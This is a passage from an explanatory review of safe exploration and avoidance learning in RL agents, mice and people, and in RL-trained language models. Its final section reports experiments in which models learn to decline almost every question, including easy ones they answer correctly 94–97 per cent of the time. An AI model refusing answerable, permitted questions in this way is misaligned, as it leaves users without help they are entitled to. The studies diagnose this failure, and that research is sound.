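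In the button task, harm in the worst half was greatest at the lowest level of optimism about harm. It was 14.3 with β_C at 0.5, 9.6 at 1 and 10.3 at 1.5. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently optimistic agent gathers more useful experience of harm and so learns to avoid it better. The evidence is weak, because the highest and lowest settings had only four runs each and the results varied widely.

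ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration. The published harm figures come from evaluation episodes, so they do not measure the harm the optimistic actions caused during training, which would matter most outside a simulator.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) learns a probabilistic model of its environment and explores where the model is uncertain, while applying the safety limit pessimistically. As and colleagues prove that, under regularity assumptions, the agent stays safe while learning and finds a near-optimal policy in finite time. They also report that a version that can learn from images achieves state-of-the-art results on difficult exploration tasks in standard safety benchmarks.

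ActSafe starts by exploring without regard to task reward, so it may perform poorly during this phase, as Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Their algorithm, SOOPER, pursues reward and information together and falls back on an existing cautious policy, which might come from a simulator or from recorded data.

Before each action, the agent checks whether

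harm so far + pessimistic harm from this action and the fallback policy afterwards < limit

If so, it takes the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. The pessimistic harm adds up, over all future steps,

predicted harm + λ_p × model uncertainty

where λ_p sets the degree of pessimism. Ma and colleagues used the same kind of penalty on uncertainty, but SOOPER applies it to the fallback policy's future, which is usually easier to predict than that of a policy still in training.

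Ignoring discounting, suppose the limit is 10, the agent has caused 3 units of harm, and the model predicts 2 more. If λ_p is 4 and the total uncertainty is 1, the sum is 3 + 2 + (4 × 1) = 9, and the agent goes ahead. If the uncertainty is 1.5, the sum is 3 + 2 + (4 × 1.5) = 11, and the fallback policy takes over. As the model improves, the same action may become acceptable under the same limit.

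#### Learning to do without the fallback

The agent trains its new policy inside the learned model, where mistakes are harmless. A simulated run ends as soon as the fallback policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback would then earn. For example, if a risky route earns 20 before the takeover and the fallback would then earn at least 25, the run is worth 45. A route that earns 60 without triggering the fallback is worth more, so the agent has a reason to look for one.

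SOOPER also adds an exploration bonus proportional to the model's uncertainty. The bonus encourages the agent to look for reward and to visit unrewarding places where it can learn which actions are safe. For example, a driver might learn how well the car grips on an empty stretch of road and then be able to pass an obstacle more closely. Wendl and colleagues prove that the agent stays within the limit in every episode with high probability, and that its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

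The proof requires a very large λ_p:

λ_p = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) × b/σ

where n is the number of dimensions of the state, b is a confidence multiplier, σ is the size of the random noise, and C is at least the largest possible harm in one step. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, b = 2 and σ = 0.1, the result is 5,940. An uncertainty of just 0.001 would then add about 6 units of harm at every step, so an agent that followed the formula might rely on the fallback for a very long time.

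#### Tests in simulation and on a model car

Wendl and colleagues used a practical version of SOOPER that measures uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks. In five simulated tasks, they trained the fallback policy under slightly wrong physics and then let the agent learn under the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within the safety limit throughout learning in every task, and it earned at least as much reward as any competing method that also stayed within the limit. It also safely improved a policy trained from two million recorded steps, and learned a balancing task from images.

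They then tested it on a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands a second. The car started with a policy from a simulator and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, it learned to earn about twice the starting policy's reward while average harm stayed within the limit. This is much stronger evidence than simulation alone, although it comes from one car on one small course.

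### Checking a policy against several possible worlds

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that uncertainty penalties can make an agent too cautious. Their algorithm, SBSRL, samples several models of how the environment might work and requires a policy to meet the safety limit in every one. If three models predict harm of 6, 8 and 12 and the limit is 10, the policy fails because of the 12, even though the average is 8.7.

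The true environment may differ from all of the samples, so the algorithm also lowers the limit slightly. The proof requires enough samples for at least one to be close to the truth. The formula is

number of samples ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − e^(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where δ is the acceptable probability of having no close sample, n is the number of state dimensions, B limits how far the starting model can be from the truth, and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With δ = 0.05 and both B and φ equal to 1, four dimensions require about 1,200 samples and seven require about 109,000. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large. They used 30 models in their smaller experiments and 5 with neural networks, so their results are evidence that the method can work with far fewer, but the theorem does not cover them.

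#### Exploration as a minimum

SBSRL has no exploration bonus. It chooses the most rewarding safe policy that satisfies

expected uncertainty along the route ≥ threshold

If the threshold is 3 units of uncertainty and the most rewarding policy passes through 4, the agent follows that policy. Once the agent has learned enough to reduce the policy's uncertainty to 2, it has to choose a more informative one. When no safe policy reaches 3, the agent stops exploring deliberately.

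Caron and colleagues had noted that a bonus is mathematically equivalent to a minimum of this kind. In practice, however, an agent with a minimum gives up no reward for exploration when its best policy is already informative enough. It also has a clear point at which to stop, unlike an agent with a persistent bonus. The threshold still needs tuning. When Vignola and colleagues set it too high, safe policies soon failed to reach it, and the agent quickly went back to pursuing reward alone, so it explored less than it did with a lower threshold.

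#### Results

SBSRL stayed within the safety limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL learned faster than two versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes before pursuing reward. These experiments used a convenient sampling method that the theorem does not cover. With another sampling method, SBSRL slightly exceeded the limit on the cart task.

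Vignola and colleagues also used the race car, starting from 25,000 recorded steps of safe but mediocre driving. They measured harm as the energy lost in collisions with the tyres and deliberately set the limit to allow light contact. In three runs of 75 episodes, the car improved on its starting policy and kept average harm within the limit, while the version that checked only the average caused more harm.

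### Correcting low estimates near past harm

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that standard methods underestimate harm. To correct this, the method in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* raises the estimate of harm only near places where harm has already happened, whereas pessimistic methods raise it wherever the agent is uncertain.

Agents underestimate harm for a reason similar to why offline agents overestimate reward. Suppose two actions would each cause 5 units of harm, and each estimate is wrong by 2, up or down with equal probability. If an agent picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate is 3 in three cases out of four and 7 in the other, for an average of 4. With ten actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 3. The error then spreads to the estimates for states that lead to this one. Gao and colleagues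 compared the estimates of two standard methods with actual harm averaged over 1,000 episodes, and found that both methods consistently underestimated harm during training.

This can be consistent with the island experiment, where agents overestimated danger, because the same agent can overestimate harm in safe places it has hardly visited and underestimate it in risky places where it chooses the least harmful action.

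Their method, MICE, stores states in which the agent came to harm. For a new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and gives each a similarity of

0.001 / (distance² + 0.001)

The *intrinsic cost* is the square root of the sum of these similarities. Before the program rescales it, the cost is about 0.95 if all ten are at a distance of 0.1, and 0.1 if all ten are at a distance of 1. Unlike a count-based exploration bonus, this cost grows as a state resembles more of the agent's past accidents.

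The harm critic learns from

actual harm + β × intrinsic cost + discounted estimate for the next state

After each update, β rises if the critic's estimate of harm was too low and falls if it was too high. The formula also multiplies β by γ^n at the nth update, so that the added cost eventually disappears and the estimates can converge to the true values. With γ = 0.99 and no estimation error, β would fall below 1 per cent of its starting value within about 30 updates.

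#### Fewer violations, but only after the first ones

Gao and colleagues tested MICE by training robots on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with speed limits, using six runs of ten million steps each. MICE exceeded the safety limit of 25 much less often than the competing methods, with similar or better reward, and in the running tasks it stayed within the limit throughout training. Robots could still cause some harm while staying within the limit.

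Performance fell when a constant replaced the intrinsic cost, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so the benefit did not come from greater caution everywhere. Taking the higher estimate of two harm critics helped, but removed only part of the bias.

MICE can use its memory only after an accident, so it cannot prevent the first one. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing recordings where accidents are too dangerous, as in driving. They also argue that the memory helps prevent forgetting. However, the memory holds examples from the latest version of the policy, whereas Lipton and colleagues' danger list was permanent. An agent that avoided a hazard for long enough might therefore lose its examples of it.

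### Optimism, pessimism and prior knowledge

The pessimistic methods have the better safety record during training, but they also start with more knowledge.

| Method | Estimate of uncertain harm | What it needs at the start |
|---|---|---|
| ORAC | Low | A cost signal and a limit |
| ActSafe | High | A calibrated model and safe starting policies |
| SOOPER | High | A calibrated model and a safe fallback policy |
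| SBSRL | Highest among the sampled models | A starting model with a known maximum error, and at least one policy that is safe under it |
| MICE | Raised near past harm | A cost signal and examples of harm |

A *calibrated* model is one whose margins of error contain the true value as often as they should. If the model is wrong about a patch of ice but its estimated uncertainty is low, a pessimistic agent may drive onto the ice, because the agent's penalty depends on that estimate. Vignola and colleagues note that no policy can be certified as safe without prior knowledge. The safe starting policy thus serves much the same purpose as a mentor, but provides the knowledge in advance.

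Pessimism can also keep an agent from ever finding good policies. SBSRL's guarantee covers only policies that the agent can reach from a safe starting policy through a continuous series of small, safe changes. If driving slowly and driving fast both avoid a skid but every speed in between causes one, an agent that starts by driving slowly has no guarantee of finding the faster policy. An optimistic agent might find it, but would skid some of the time while learning.

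Whether optimism or pessimism about harm is preferable depends on how much damage one mistake can do. Optimism suits a building controller, where an error means a few uncomfortable hours and the agent can then correct its estimate. If the first mistake could be fatal, the correction would come too late, so pessimism is better, provided that somebody can supply a safe starting policy.

### What the benchmarks cannot show

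The navigation tasks in Safety Gymnasium reward the agent for every bit of progress towards the goal, so it hardly needs to explore. They test well whether an agent can avoid obstacles on the way to a goal it can already detect, but not whether it would freeze when reward is rare. The guarded maze tests this more directly, but it is very small.

The limits also allow repeated harm. In the navigation tasks, a collision counts as 1 unit, so an agent can hit several obstacles in an episode and still meet a limit of 10. SOOPER and SBSRL limit average total harm, so a policy could meet the limit even if it caused a disaster in a small fraction of episodes. ORAC addresses this by using CVaR, but only for bad outcomes that its critics have learned to predict.

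In the simulators, the cost signal accurately records every collision and covers every kind of harm that counts. Outside them, an agent exploring an unfamiliar place may encounter a kind of harm that nobody thought to measure, and neither optimism nor pessimism about the measured cost would make it more careful there.

All of these agents also learned in episodes and were reset after each one, including the race car, which went back to its starting position. Wendl and colleagues, like Vignola and colleagues, name learning without resets as a problem for future work. The experiments therefore don't show whether such an agent could explore safely if it had to continue from wherever its last mistake left it.

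## Studies of mice and people

Unlike simulated agents, whose designers choose how cautious they are, mice already differ widely in caution when an experiment begins. In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction* (2022), Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues let 26 mice get used to an open arena over two days, then put an unfamiliar object near one corner. The object was harmless and gave no reward.

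### Twenty-six mice and one object

In the first ten minutes, all the mice approached the object nose first, with their tails pointing away from it, and then backed off. Only some later let their tails come closer to the object than their noses, which the researchers took as a sign of relaxed engagement.

These differences lasted. The time a mouse spent near the object on the first day correlated with its time there on the second day (0.87) and the fourth day (0.66), but not significantly with the time it had spent in the same spot before the object was there.

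In *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, Shen and Dayan (2025) sorted the same mice into three groups. A visit here is any stretch of time a mouse spends within 7 cm of the object. A visit is cautious if the mouse's tail stays behind throughout and confident otherwise.

| Group | Mice | Cautious visits | Confident visits |
|---|---|---|---|
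| Brave | 12 | At first | Frequent, then less so |
| Intermediate | 5 | At first | No decline over time |
| Timid | 9 | Throughout, usually less often later | None |

Classifying mice as brave or intermediate is partly a matter of judgement, because the later decline was not statistically significant in some of the brave mice.

### A mouse that imagines a predator

In Shen and Dayan's model, a mouse in its nest chooses between staying, approaching an object cautiously and approaching it confidently. A visit lasts two, three or four steps. The mouse imagines that a predator may detect it during the visit, and that it will then either escape or die. It is more likely to escape if it approached cautiously, but it learns less about the object.

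The longer the mouse stays, the greater the chance of detection:

hazard at step τ = 1 − (1 − θ₂) × (1 − θ₃) × … × (1 − θ_τ)

θ₃ is the extra risk of the third step. Going back to the nest resets the hazard, so the mouse has a reason to make many short visits instead of one long one.

The mouse does not know the θs, so it has a beta distribution for each. The distribution works like a tally of imagined outcomes, in which *a* counts detections and *b* counts safe outcomes, and it gives an estimate of *a*/(*a* + *b*). A visit without detection adds 1 to *b* for each step the mouse reached. No predator ever came, so the estimates could only fall.

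An exploration bonus draws the mouse out of the nest. It comes from a pool that runs down as the mouse inspects the object:

bonus for one step = ω × what is left in the pool

For a confident step, ω is 1.1 divided by the initial size of the pool, and for a cautious step it is 0.89 times that value. The first confident step therefore always gives a bonus of 1.1, and a larger pool makes the mouse's interest last longer without making it stronger at the start. The pool also refills by a fixed amount on every turn, as if the mouse were forgetting what it had learned or expecting the object to change.

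The mouse maximises the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of its future rewards, which is their average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. It is neutral towards risk when α is 1 and becomes more averse as α falls, because it gives more weight to the worst outcomes.

### Why short visits teach a timid mouse so little

Suppose two mice start with the same estimate of θ₂, but one revises it more readily than the other. θ₃ is 0.1 for the flexible mouse and 0.4 for the inflexible one. Both make only two-step visits.

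| | Flexible mouse | Inflexible mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Starting tally for θ₂ | 1 detection, 3 safe | 25 detections, 75 safe |
| θ₂ at the start | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| θ₂ after one visit | 1/5 = 0.20 | 25/101 = 0.248 |
| θ₂ after ten visits | 1/14 = 0.07 | 25/110 = 0.23 |
| Three-step hazard at the start | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Three-step hazard after ten visits | 0.16 | 0.54 |

After ten safe visits, the flexible mouse has cut its estimate of θ₂ by about 70 per cent and the inflexible mouse by 9 per cent. A two-step visit provides no evidence about θ₃, so the inflexible mouse's three-step hazard can't fall below 0.4 however many such visits it makes.

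Meanwhile, the bonus for a cautious step shrinks from about 0.98 to 0.12 after twenty steps, if the pool starts at 10 and does not refill. The flexible mouse loses its fear at about the same rate as its interest, so it can go on to longer, confident visits. The inflexible mouse loses most of its interest while its fear is nearly intact, so it stays in the nest.

These numbers are illustrative, but the fitted values have the same pattern. The average starting estimate of θ₂ was similar in brave and timid mice, at 0.22 and 0.28. Timid mice had higher estimates for the later steps and revised their estimates less readily.

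Unlike an agent caught by the hot stove effect, a timid mouse in this model is pessimistic from the start, without any bad experience, and leaves too soon to find out that it is wrong. It still returns from time to time because the pool refills. Shen and Dayan's model predicts that even the most timid mouse would eventually approach with confidence, though perhaps after a very long time. The experiment was too short to test this.

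### Nine parameters for each mouse

Shen and Dayan fitted the model to each mouse separately. They simulated many mice with different parameters, kept those whose visits most resembled the real mouse's, and repeated the process with variations on the ones they kept. The simulated mice reproduced the main differences in how long visits lasted, how often they happened, and when a mouse changed from cautious to confident.

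The model cannot reproduce the few mice that made shorter visits later on, because visits in the model can only become longer. It also does not reproduce well the mice that went abruptly from the shortest visits to the longest.

The model fits the mice well, but it has nine adjustable parameters for each one: six for the mouse's beliefs about the hazard, α, the size of the pool and the rate at which it refills. The researchers fitted these to only four or five summary figures per mouse, and they had also chosen other constants to suit the same 26 animals. The results show that a conflict between imagined danger and a fading bonus can produce all three kinds of behaviour, but they are weak evidence that this happens in real mice. A stronger test would be to predict how new mice behave, or how the same mice respond to a different object.

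### Pessimism or risk aversion

The fits could not distinguish a mouse that expects danger from one that dislikes risk, because CVaR can multiply the probability of the worst outcome by up to 1/α. Suppose mouse A is risk-neutral and starts with a tally of 4 detections and 6 safe outcomes, while mouse B has an α of 0.5 and starts with a tally of 2 and 8. Mouse A estimates the chance of detection at 0.4 and mouse B estimates it at 0.2, but both act as if it were 0.4.

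After n safe visits, mouse A's estimate is 4/(10 + n). Mouse B's is 2/(10 + n), which it doubles. The two mice treat detection as equally likely after every safe visit, so watching them with a harmless object would never reveal the difference. (In the full model the match is only approximate, because a low α also inflates the chance of dying after detection.)

Shen and Dayan found this trade-off in the fits for all three groups. They also report that a model without risk aversion fitted the full range of behaviour equally well when the starting beliefs varied between mice. Differences in α could not reproduce all the patterns when every mouse had the same starting beliefs. The mouse data therefore provide some support for differences in belief but do not specifically require CVaR.

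Nine other mice, which already knew the object but met it in a new setting, show how easily the two can be confused. Eight of them behaved like brave mice. Their fitted α was higher on average than that of 11 brave mice that had never seen the object. If α is a lasting trait, getting to know an object should not raise it. Shen and Dayan call the result surprising and say they cannot tell whether α really differed.

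Exposing the mice to a real threat could distinguish the two explanations. If something startled the mice on one visit in ten, mouse A's estimate would settle at 0.1, while mouse B would keep acting as if the chance were 0.2. Shen and Dayan likewise point out that risk aversion still affects behaviour after learning is complete, and suggest testing mice in a series of environments.

### Threat prediction in the tail of the striatum

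Akiti and colleagues had explained the same behaviour without planning or an imagined predator. Their explanation centres on *dopamine*, a chemical messenger in the brain that many researchers think signals errors in predicting reward. Dopamine seems to have a different role in the tail of the *striatum*, a region deep in the brain.

The researchers recorded dopamine there in 15 mice. Dopamine rose around the moment a mouse was closest to the object and began to retreat. Mice with larger responses spent less time near the object and took longer to expose their tails.

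To test whether dopamine caused the caution, Akiti and colleagues destroyed the neurons that supply it to this region in 17 mice and gave 17 others a sham operation. The mice without these neurons spent more time near the object (p = 0.030) and made more visits with their tails exposed (p = 0.010), but they still began with cautious visits. This experiment is the strongest evidence in either mouse study because it relies on an intervention rather than a fitted curve.

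#### Fear that grows although nothing happens

In Akiti and colleagues' model, the mouse starts with a guess about how threatening the object is, based on how strongly it stands out. It learns by *temporal-difference* updates, in which the estimate for one moment moves towards the estimate for the next. A simplified version needs two rules, which apply together on each visit:

new threat at the object = old + 0.1 × (0 − old)

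new threat nearby = old + 0.1 × (old threat at the object − old threat nearby)

The zero in the first rule is the harm that actually occurs. Suppose the mouse stays away once the threat nearby exceeds 0.5. If its first guess is 1, the threat nearby rises from 0 to a peak of 0.39 after nine visits and then declines, so the mouse keeps coming and ends up unafraid. If its first guess is 2, the threat nearby reaches 0.58 after four visits. The mouse then stays away, learns nothing more and remains afraid. Another 18 visits would have brought its estimate back below 0.5.

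The model explains why a mouse may investigate an object at first and avoid it later. The researchers add uncertainty about the threat to explain the mice's initial cautious posture. Even mice familiar with the object adopted this posture when they met it unexpectedly.

Earlier recordings fit the idea of an initial guess. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling in ventral and posterior striatum in mice* (Menegas, Babayan and colleagues, 2017) reports that dopamine in the tail of the striatum responded strongly to new cues, and that the response then declined by an amount that depended on what each cue predicted. But dopamine there also responded to rewards and neutral stimuli, so it is not purely a threat signal. Akiti and colleagues describe an alternative model in which dopamine signals how much attention an object deserves, and this model also predicts varied patterns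 of approach and avoidance.

### How to tell the two models apart

Akiti and colleagues' model has the advantage that they measured and manipulated its brain signal, dopamine. Shen and Dayan's model covers more of the behaviour, including the length of visits and the occasional returns of timid mice. In the dopamine model, a mouse that avoids the object has no reason to go back. Both models could be partly right. Shen and Dayan suggest that dopamine might set the mouse's initial belief about the hazard, or how bad it would be to encounter the threat.

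The two models differ in how fear changes during the first few visits. In the dopamine model, a timid mouse's fear near the object rises before it falls. In Shen and Dayan's model, fear can only fall, and the mouse stays away because its interest falls faster.

An experimenter could therefore make a timid mouse visit the object a few more times soon after it starts avoiding the object. In the dopamine model with a first guess of 2, five more visits would raise the threat near the object from 0.58 to 0.77, whereas in Shen and Dayan's model, each safe visit would make the mouse a little less afraid. The experimenter would have to judge fear by the mouse's posture as well as by how often it returned, because the extra visits would also use up its interest in the object. Both models predict that the mouse would be bolder after many forced visits.

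### People who avoid good options

In human experiments, researchers can control the payoffs and ask people what they believe. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, had 101 online participants play beekeepers. The bees in each hive varied in four features: legs, wings, body pattern and antennae. Bees were dangerous only if they had a particular combination of two of these features, such as six legs and stripes, and the other two features didn't matter. Harvesting from a friendly hive added 2 cents to the participant's bonus, harvesting from a dangerous one subtracted 10 cents, and avoiding a hive changed nothing.

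One group learned what was in every hive, including those they avoided, while the other learned only what was in the hives they harvested. After 64 hives, everyone took a test without feedback.

| | Told about every hive | Told only after harvesting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices in the test | 81.5% | 71.5% |
| Choices consistent with a one-feature rule | 74% | 83% |
| Estimated share of dangerous hives (true share 25%) | 28.2% | 35.8% |

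The differences in the first two rows were statistically significant, and the third was borderline. People who learned only by harvesting tended to adopt a rule such as "avoid all striped bees". This rule never leads to a sting, but it misses a third of the friendly hives. It is also a decoy in Slivkins and colleagues' sense, because people who avoid a hive expect to get nothing and do get nothing.

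People went wrong by generalising from one dangerous variety of bee to harmless ones that shared a feature with it, much as the agents on the island undervalued dry land after falling into the water. Bad luck played no part, because each variety always had the same payoff. In the first 16 trials, those who had to harvest to learn approached more hives than the other group did, but they stopped exploring too early.

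Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task with a standard model of how people learn categories. The model fell into the trap when it received feedback only on hives it approached. It escaped when it received the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen hives, so the trap was caused by the selection of evidence, not the amount.

#### How reliable the effect is

*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) extended this work in a series of experiments and reports that people still fell into the trap when the researchers tried measures designed to prevent it. In the first experiment, people who learned only by harvesting followed one-feature rules more closely than people with full feedback. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in an entry also titled *The limits of learning*, puts the difference at 0.60 standard deviations in the original and 0.46 in a 2023 replication. If the scores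 follow a normal distribution, a random person from the first group would follow a one-feature rule more closely than a random person from the second about 66 per cent of the time in the original and 63 per cent in the replication. FORRT also lists a second successful replication, from 2021.

*Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025) reports five experiments in which people who had fallen into a learning trap watched a partner use the best rule. A significant number escaped, but most did not. A person may see a partner approach a striped bee without working out the rule behind the choice, whereas Mentee starts with its mentor's policy among its hypotheses.

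Children may be less prone to such traps. Liquin and Gopnik (2022) found in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* that preschool and early school-age children explored more than adults and learned the true structure of the task better. But exploring in a task like this can bring more losses, so better learning does not necessarily mean a higher score.

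### The same losses in a different order

In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) tested whether early losses make the trap more likely. They recruited 456 people for a similar game with three features, in which a friendly bee gave 1 point and a dangerous one took away 3.

Suppose bees are dangerous only if they have both two legs and spots. Bees with just one of these features are safe, and a learner has to meet both safe kinds to see that neither feature is dangerous by itself. One group of participants saw a sequence designed to promote the trap, in which they met only one of these kinds before the first dangerous bees and did not meet the other until the nineteenth trial. A second group saw a sequence designed to prevent it, in which they met both kinds before any dangerous bees.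 A third group saw the bees in random order.

The table shows the final-test behavior of people who had received feedback only on bees they approached. Each group had 75 or 76 people.

| Early sequence | One-feature rule | Correct two-feature rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.3% | 48% | 30.7% |
| Designed to promote the trap | 42.7% | 40% | 17.3% |
| Designed to prevent the trap | 28.9% | 54% | 17.1% |

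The sequence designed to promote the trap doubled the share of people who fell into it compared with random order, a difference of 21 percentage points with a margin of error of about 15. With full feedback, no more than 8 per cent followed a one-feature rule after any sequence.

Comparing the two designed sequences is more informative, because their first 24 trials contained the same bees, six of them dangerous, in a different order. The island experiment had no such comparison. The two sequences differed by 14 points, but the margin of error was again about 15, so the test results alone leave some doubt about how much order matters. The trap was also no less common with the prevention sequence than with random order.

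Among people who received feedback only after approaching, those who fell into the trap of mainly using a one-feature rule finished with 98 points on average, while those who mainly used the correct rule finished with 123. Everyone started with 50.

A sting in these games means losing a few cents or points. The experiments show that people stop exploring too early even when mistakes do little harm, but the experiments don't show how people explore when a mistake could injure them. Larger losses might make people avoid more, or pay closer attention to which features matter.

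### Anxiety and expecting to fail

Some researchers hope that models of avoidance will help to explain anxiety. *Thinking computationally in translational psychiatry* (Yamamori and Robinson, 2024) describes how its authors and a colleague adapted an animal test, the Vogel conflict task, to study anxious avoidance in people. In such tasks, participants choose repeatedly between the same two options. Researchers can then fit a reinforcement learning model to the choices to estimate, for example, how much weight participants give punishment relative to reward, which they could not learn just by counting avoided options.

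Yamamori and Robinson also warn against comparing species by their outward behaviour. An animal may look anxious for very different reasons than a person does, and the process behind human anxiety may produce different behaviour in an animal, so a timid mouse is not necessarily a model of an anxious patient.

They simulate another possible cause of timidity in the elevated plus maze, a common test for rodents. The maze has two kinds of arm: enclosed ones, which are safe, and open ones, from which an animal could fall. The simulated animal's *pessimism* is its lack of confidence that it will avoid harm later. In a simplified form,

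value of a step = (1 − pessimism) × best outcome + pessimism × worst outcome

Suppose the open arm offers a reward of 2 and a fall carries a penalty of 10. With a pessimism of 0.1, stepping out is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8, and the animal explores. Raising the pessimism to 0.2 lowers that value to −0.4, and the animal stays in the enclosed arm.

This animal may know exactly how wide the platform is and where the edge lies, but it avoids the open arm because it does not trust itself to keep away from the edge. In a simple test, it could behave the same way as a mouse that expects predators or dislikes risk, so researchers cannot identify the cause from time spent in the open. Its pessimism protects it from falls but also prevents it from learning how well it can keep its balance.

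## Experiments on language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model can avoid mistakes by replying "I don't know". It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its policy gives every possible next token a probability. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks the final answer and sets the reward.

Declining to answer is only analogous to staying in the corner of the grid, because a model that declines still gets the next question, and a wrong answer during training harms nobody.

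### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −c for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is p − c(1 − p). This is positive only if p is above a threshold of c/(1 + c), which is 0.5 for c = 1 and 0.9 for c = 9. If the reward for declining is r instead of 0, the threshold becomes (c + r)/(1 + c).

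*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with c = 1 and varied the reward for declining to answer. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model could consult retrieved documents.

| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
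| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

When the reward for declining is −1, the same as for a wrong answer, the model always does better to guess. Raising the reward for declining to 0 reduced wrong answers by 20 points and right answers by less than 4. Raising it again to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by less than 4 more points and right answers by another 6.

The model trained with a reward of 0 mostly declined the right questions. It declined 84.5 per cent of the time on a set of questions that almost no method could answer.

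### Models that decline almost everything

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, ran a similar experiment on two small models, Granite 2B and Qwen 4B, with multiple-choice medical questions and c = 1.

| Reward for declining | Threshold for answering | Granite: right / declined | Qwen: right / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 0% | 60.6% / 0% |
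| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 7% | 60.0% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% / 78% | 55.7% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 41% |

Granite lost very little reward by declining every question when declining earned 0.3, although this looks like freezing. When declining earned 0, Granite got 15 per cent of the questions right and 6 per cent wrong. The same behaviour at 0.3 would have earned about 0.32 a question, against 0.30 for declining everything. That difference is too small to be meaningful on a test set of only about 100 questions.

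A second experiment, on open-ended mathematics problems, produced a clearer failure. Granite almost never declined to answer these problems before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no such responses to reward. Jha and colleagues call this insufficient exploration. The trained model answered every question and got 66 per cent right, for an average score of 0.32 per question.

They then tried teaching the model by example, before reinforcement learning, to decline the questions it had got wrong. After reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 for declining, this version declined 96.1 per cent of the problems and got 1.9 per cent right. Its average reward was about 0, although the same model could have earned 0.32.

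Teaching by example can have this effect even without reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues trained Llama to decline factual questions it could not answer. The model then declined 91.3 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, although it had solved 83 per cent of them before that training.

### How hard questions silence easy ones

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can stop answering questions that it would get right. In their analysis, the model first chooses whether to answer, with a probability p that depends on an internal score v. Training changes the score in proportion to

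p(1 − p) × [(1 + c)q − c − β(v − v₀)]

where q is the chance that the answer would be right and v₀ is the score before training. The term with β is the *anchor*, a standard penalty for moving away from the original model.

Suppose c is 4.5, and the model would get half the questions right 90 per cent of the time and the other half 20 per cent of the time. Answering is worth 0.45 on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one, averaging about −1.5. If both kinds of question share much of the same score, the losses on the hard ones lower it for the easy ones too.

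Once p has fallen to 0.001, the factor p(1 − p) is also about 0.001, compared with 0.25 at p = 0.5. This factor multiplies both the reward and the anchor, so neither does much to raise p again. The average reward still rises from −1.5 towards 0, which looks like progress on the training curve.

A model with a separate score for every question would not collapse. The agents on the island had a similar problem, because their network gave safe and dangerous squares the same low value.

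#### The test on questions the model could answer

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia and tested it on 500 easy questions. Whenever they forced it to answer, it was right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. Yet in all three runs, its median probability of choosing to answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps.

A control experiment removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence that the penalties on hard questions caused the silence on easy ones.

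In a single run, a 7B model also collapsed within ten steps. It gave no answers for about 6,000 more steps and then recovered, with a median back at 1.0 but an average of only 0.65. The researchers chose the training mixture so that answering everything would lose reward, and they had the model's first token determine whether it answered. They did not test refusals in free text.

They suggest that *TruthRL* avoided the collapse because c was only 1 and its training data probably made answering worthwhile on average.

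#### A penalty that loses its size

The designer's choice of c can also have less effect than intended. *TruthRL* and many other projects use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and scores each one by

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If the model declines seven times out of eight and gives one wrong answer, that answer scores −2.65 whether the penalty c is 1, 4.5 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's size. A right answer in its place would score +2.65. When answers are this rare, the model therefore learns to answer whenever it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, even if the designer chose c = 9 to require 90 per cent.

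#### Declining only after training

Che and colleagues propose that the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. The designer applies the threshold only when people use the model. The reward is

2 × (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + 1 − (outcome − confidence)²

where the outcome is also 1 or 0. A confidence of 0.8 earns 2.96 if the answer is right and 0.36 if it is wrong.

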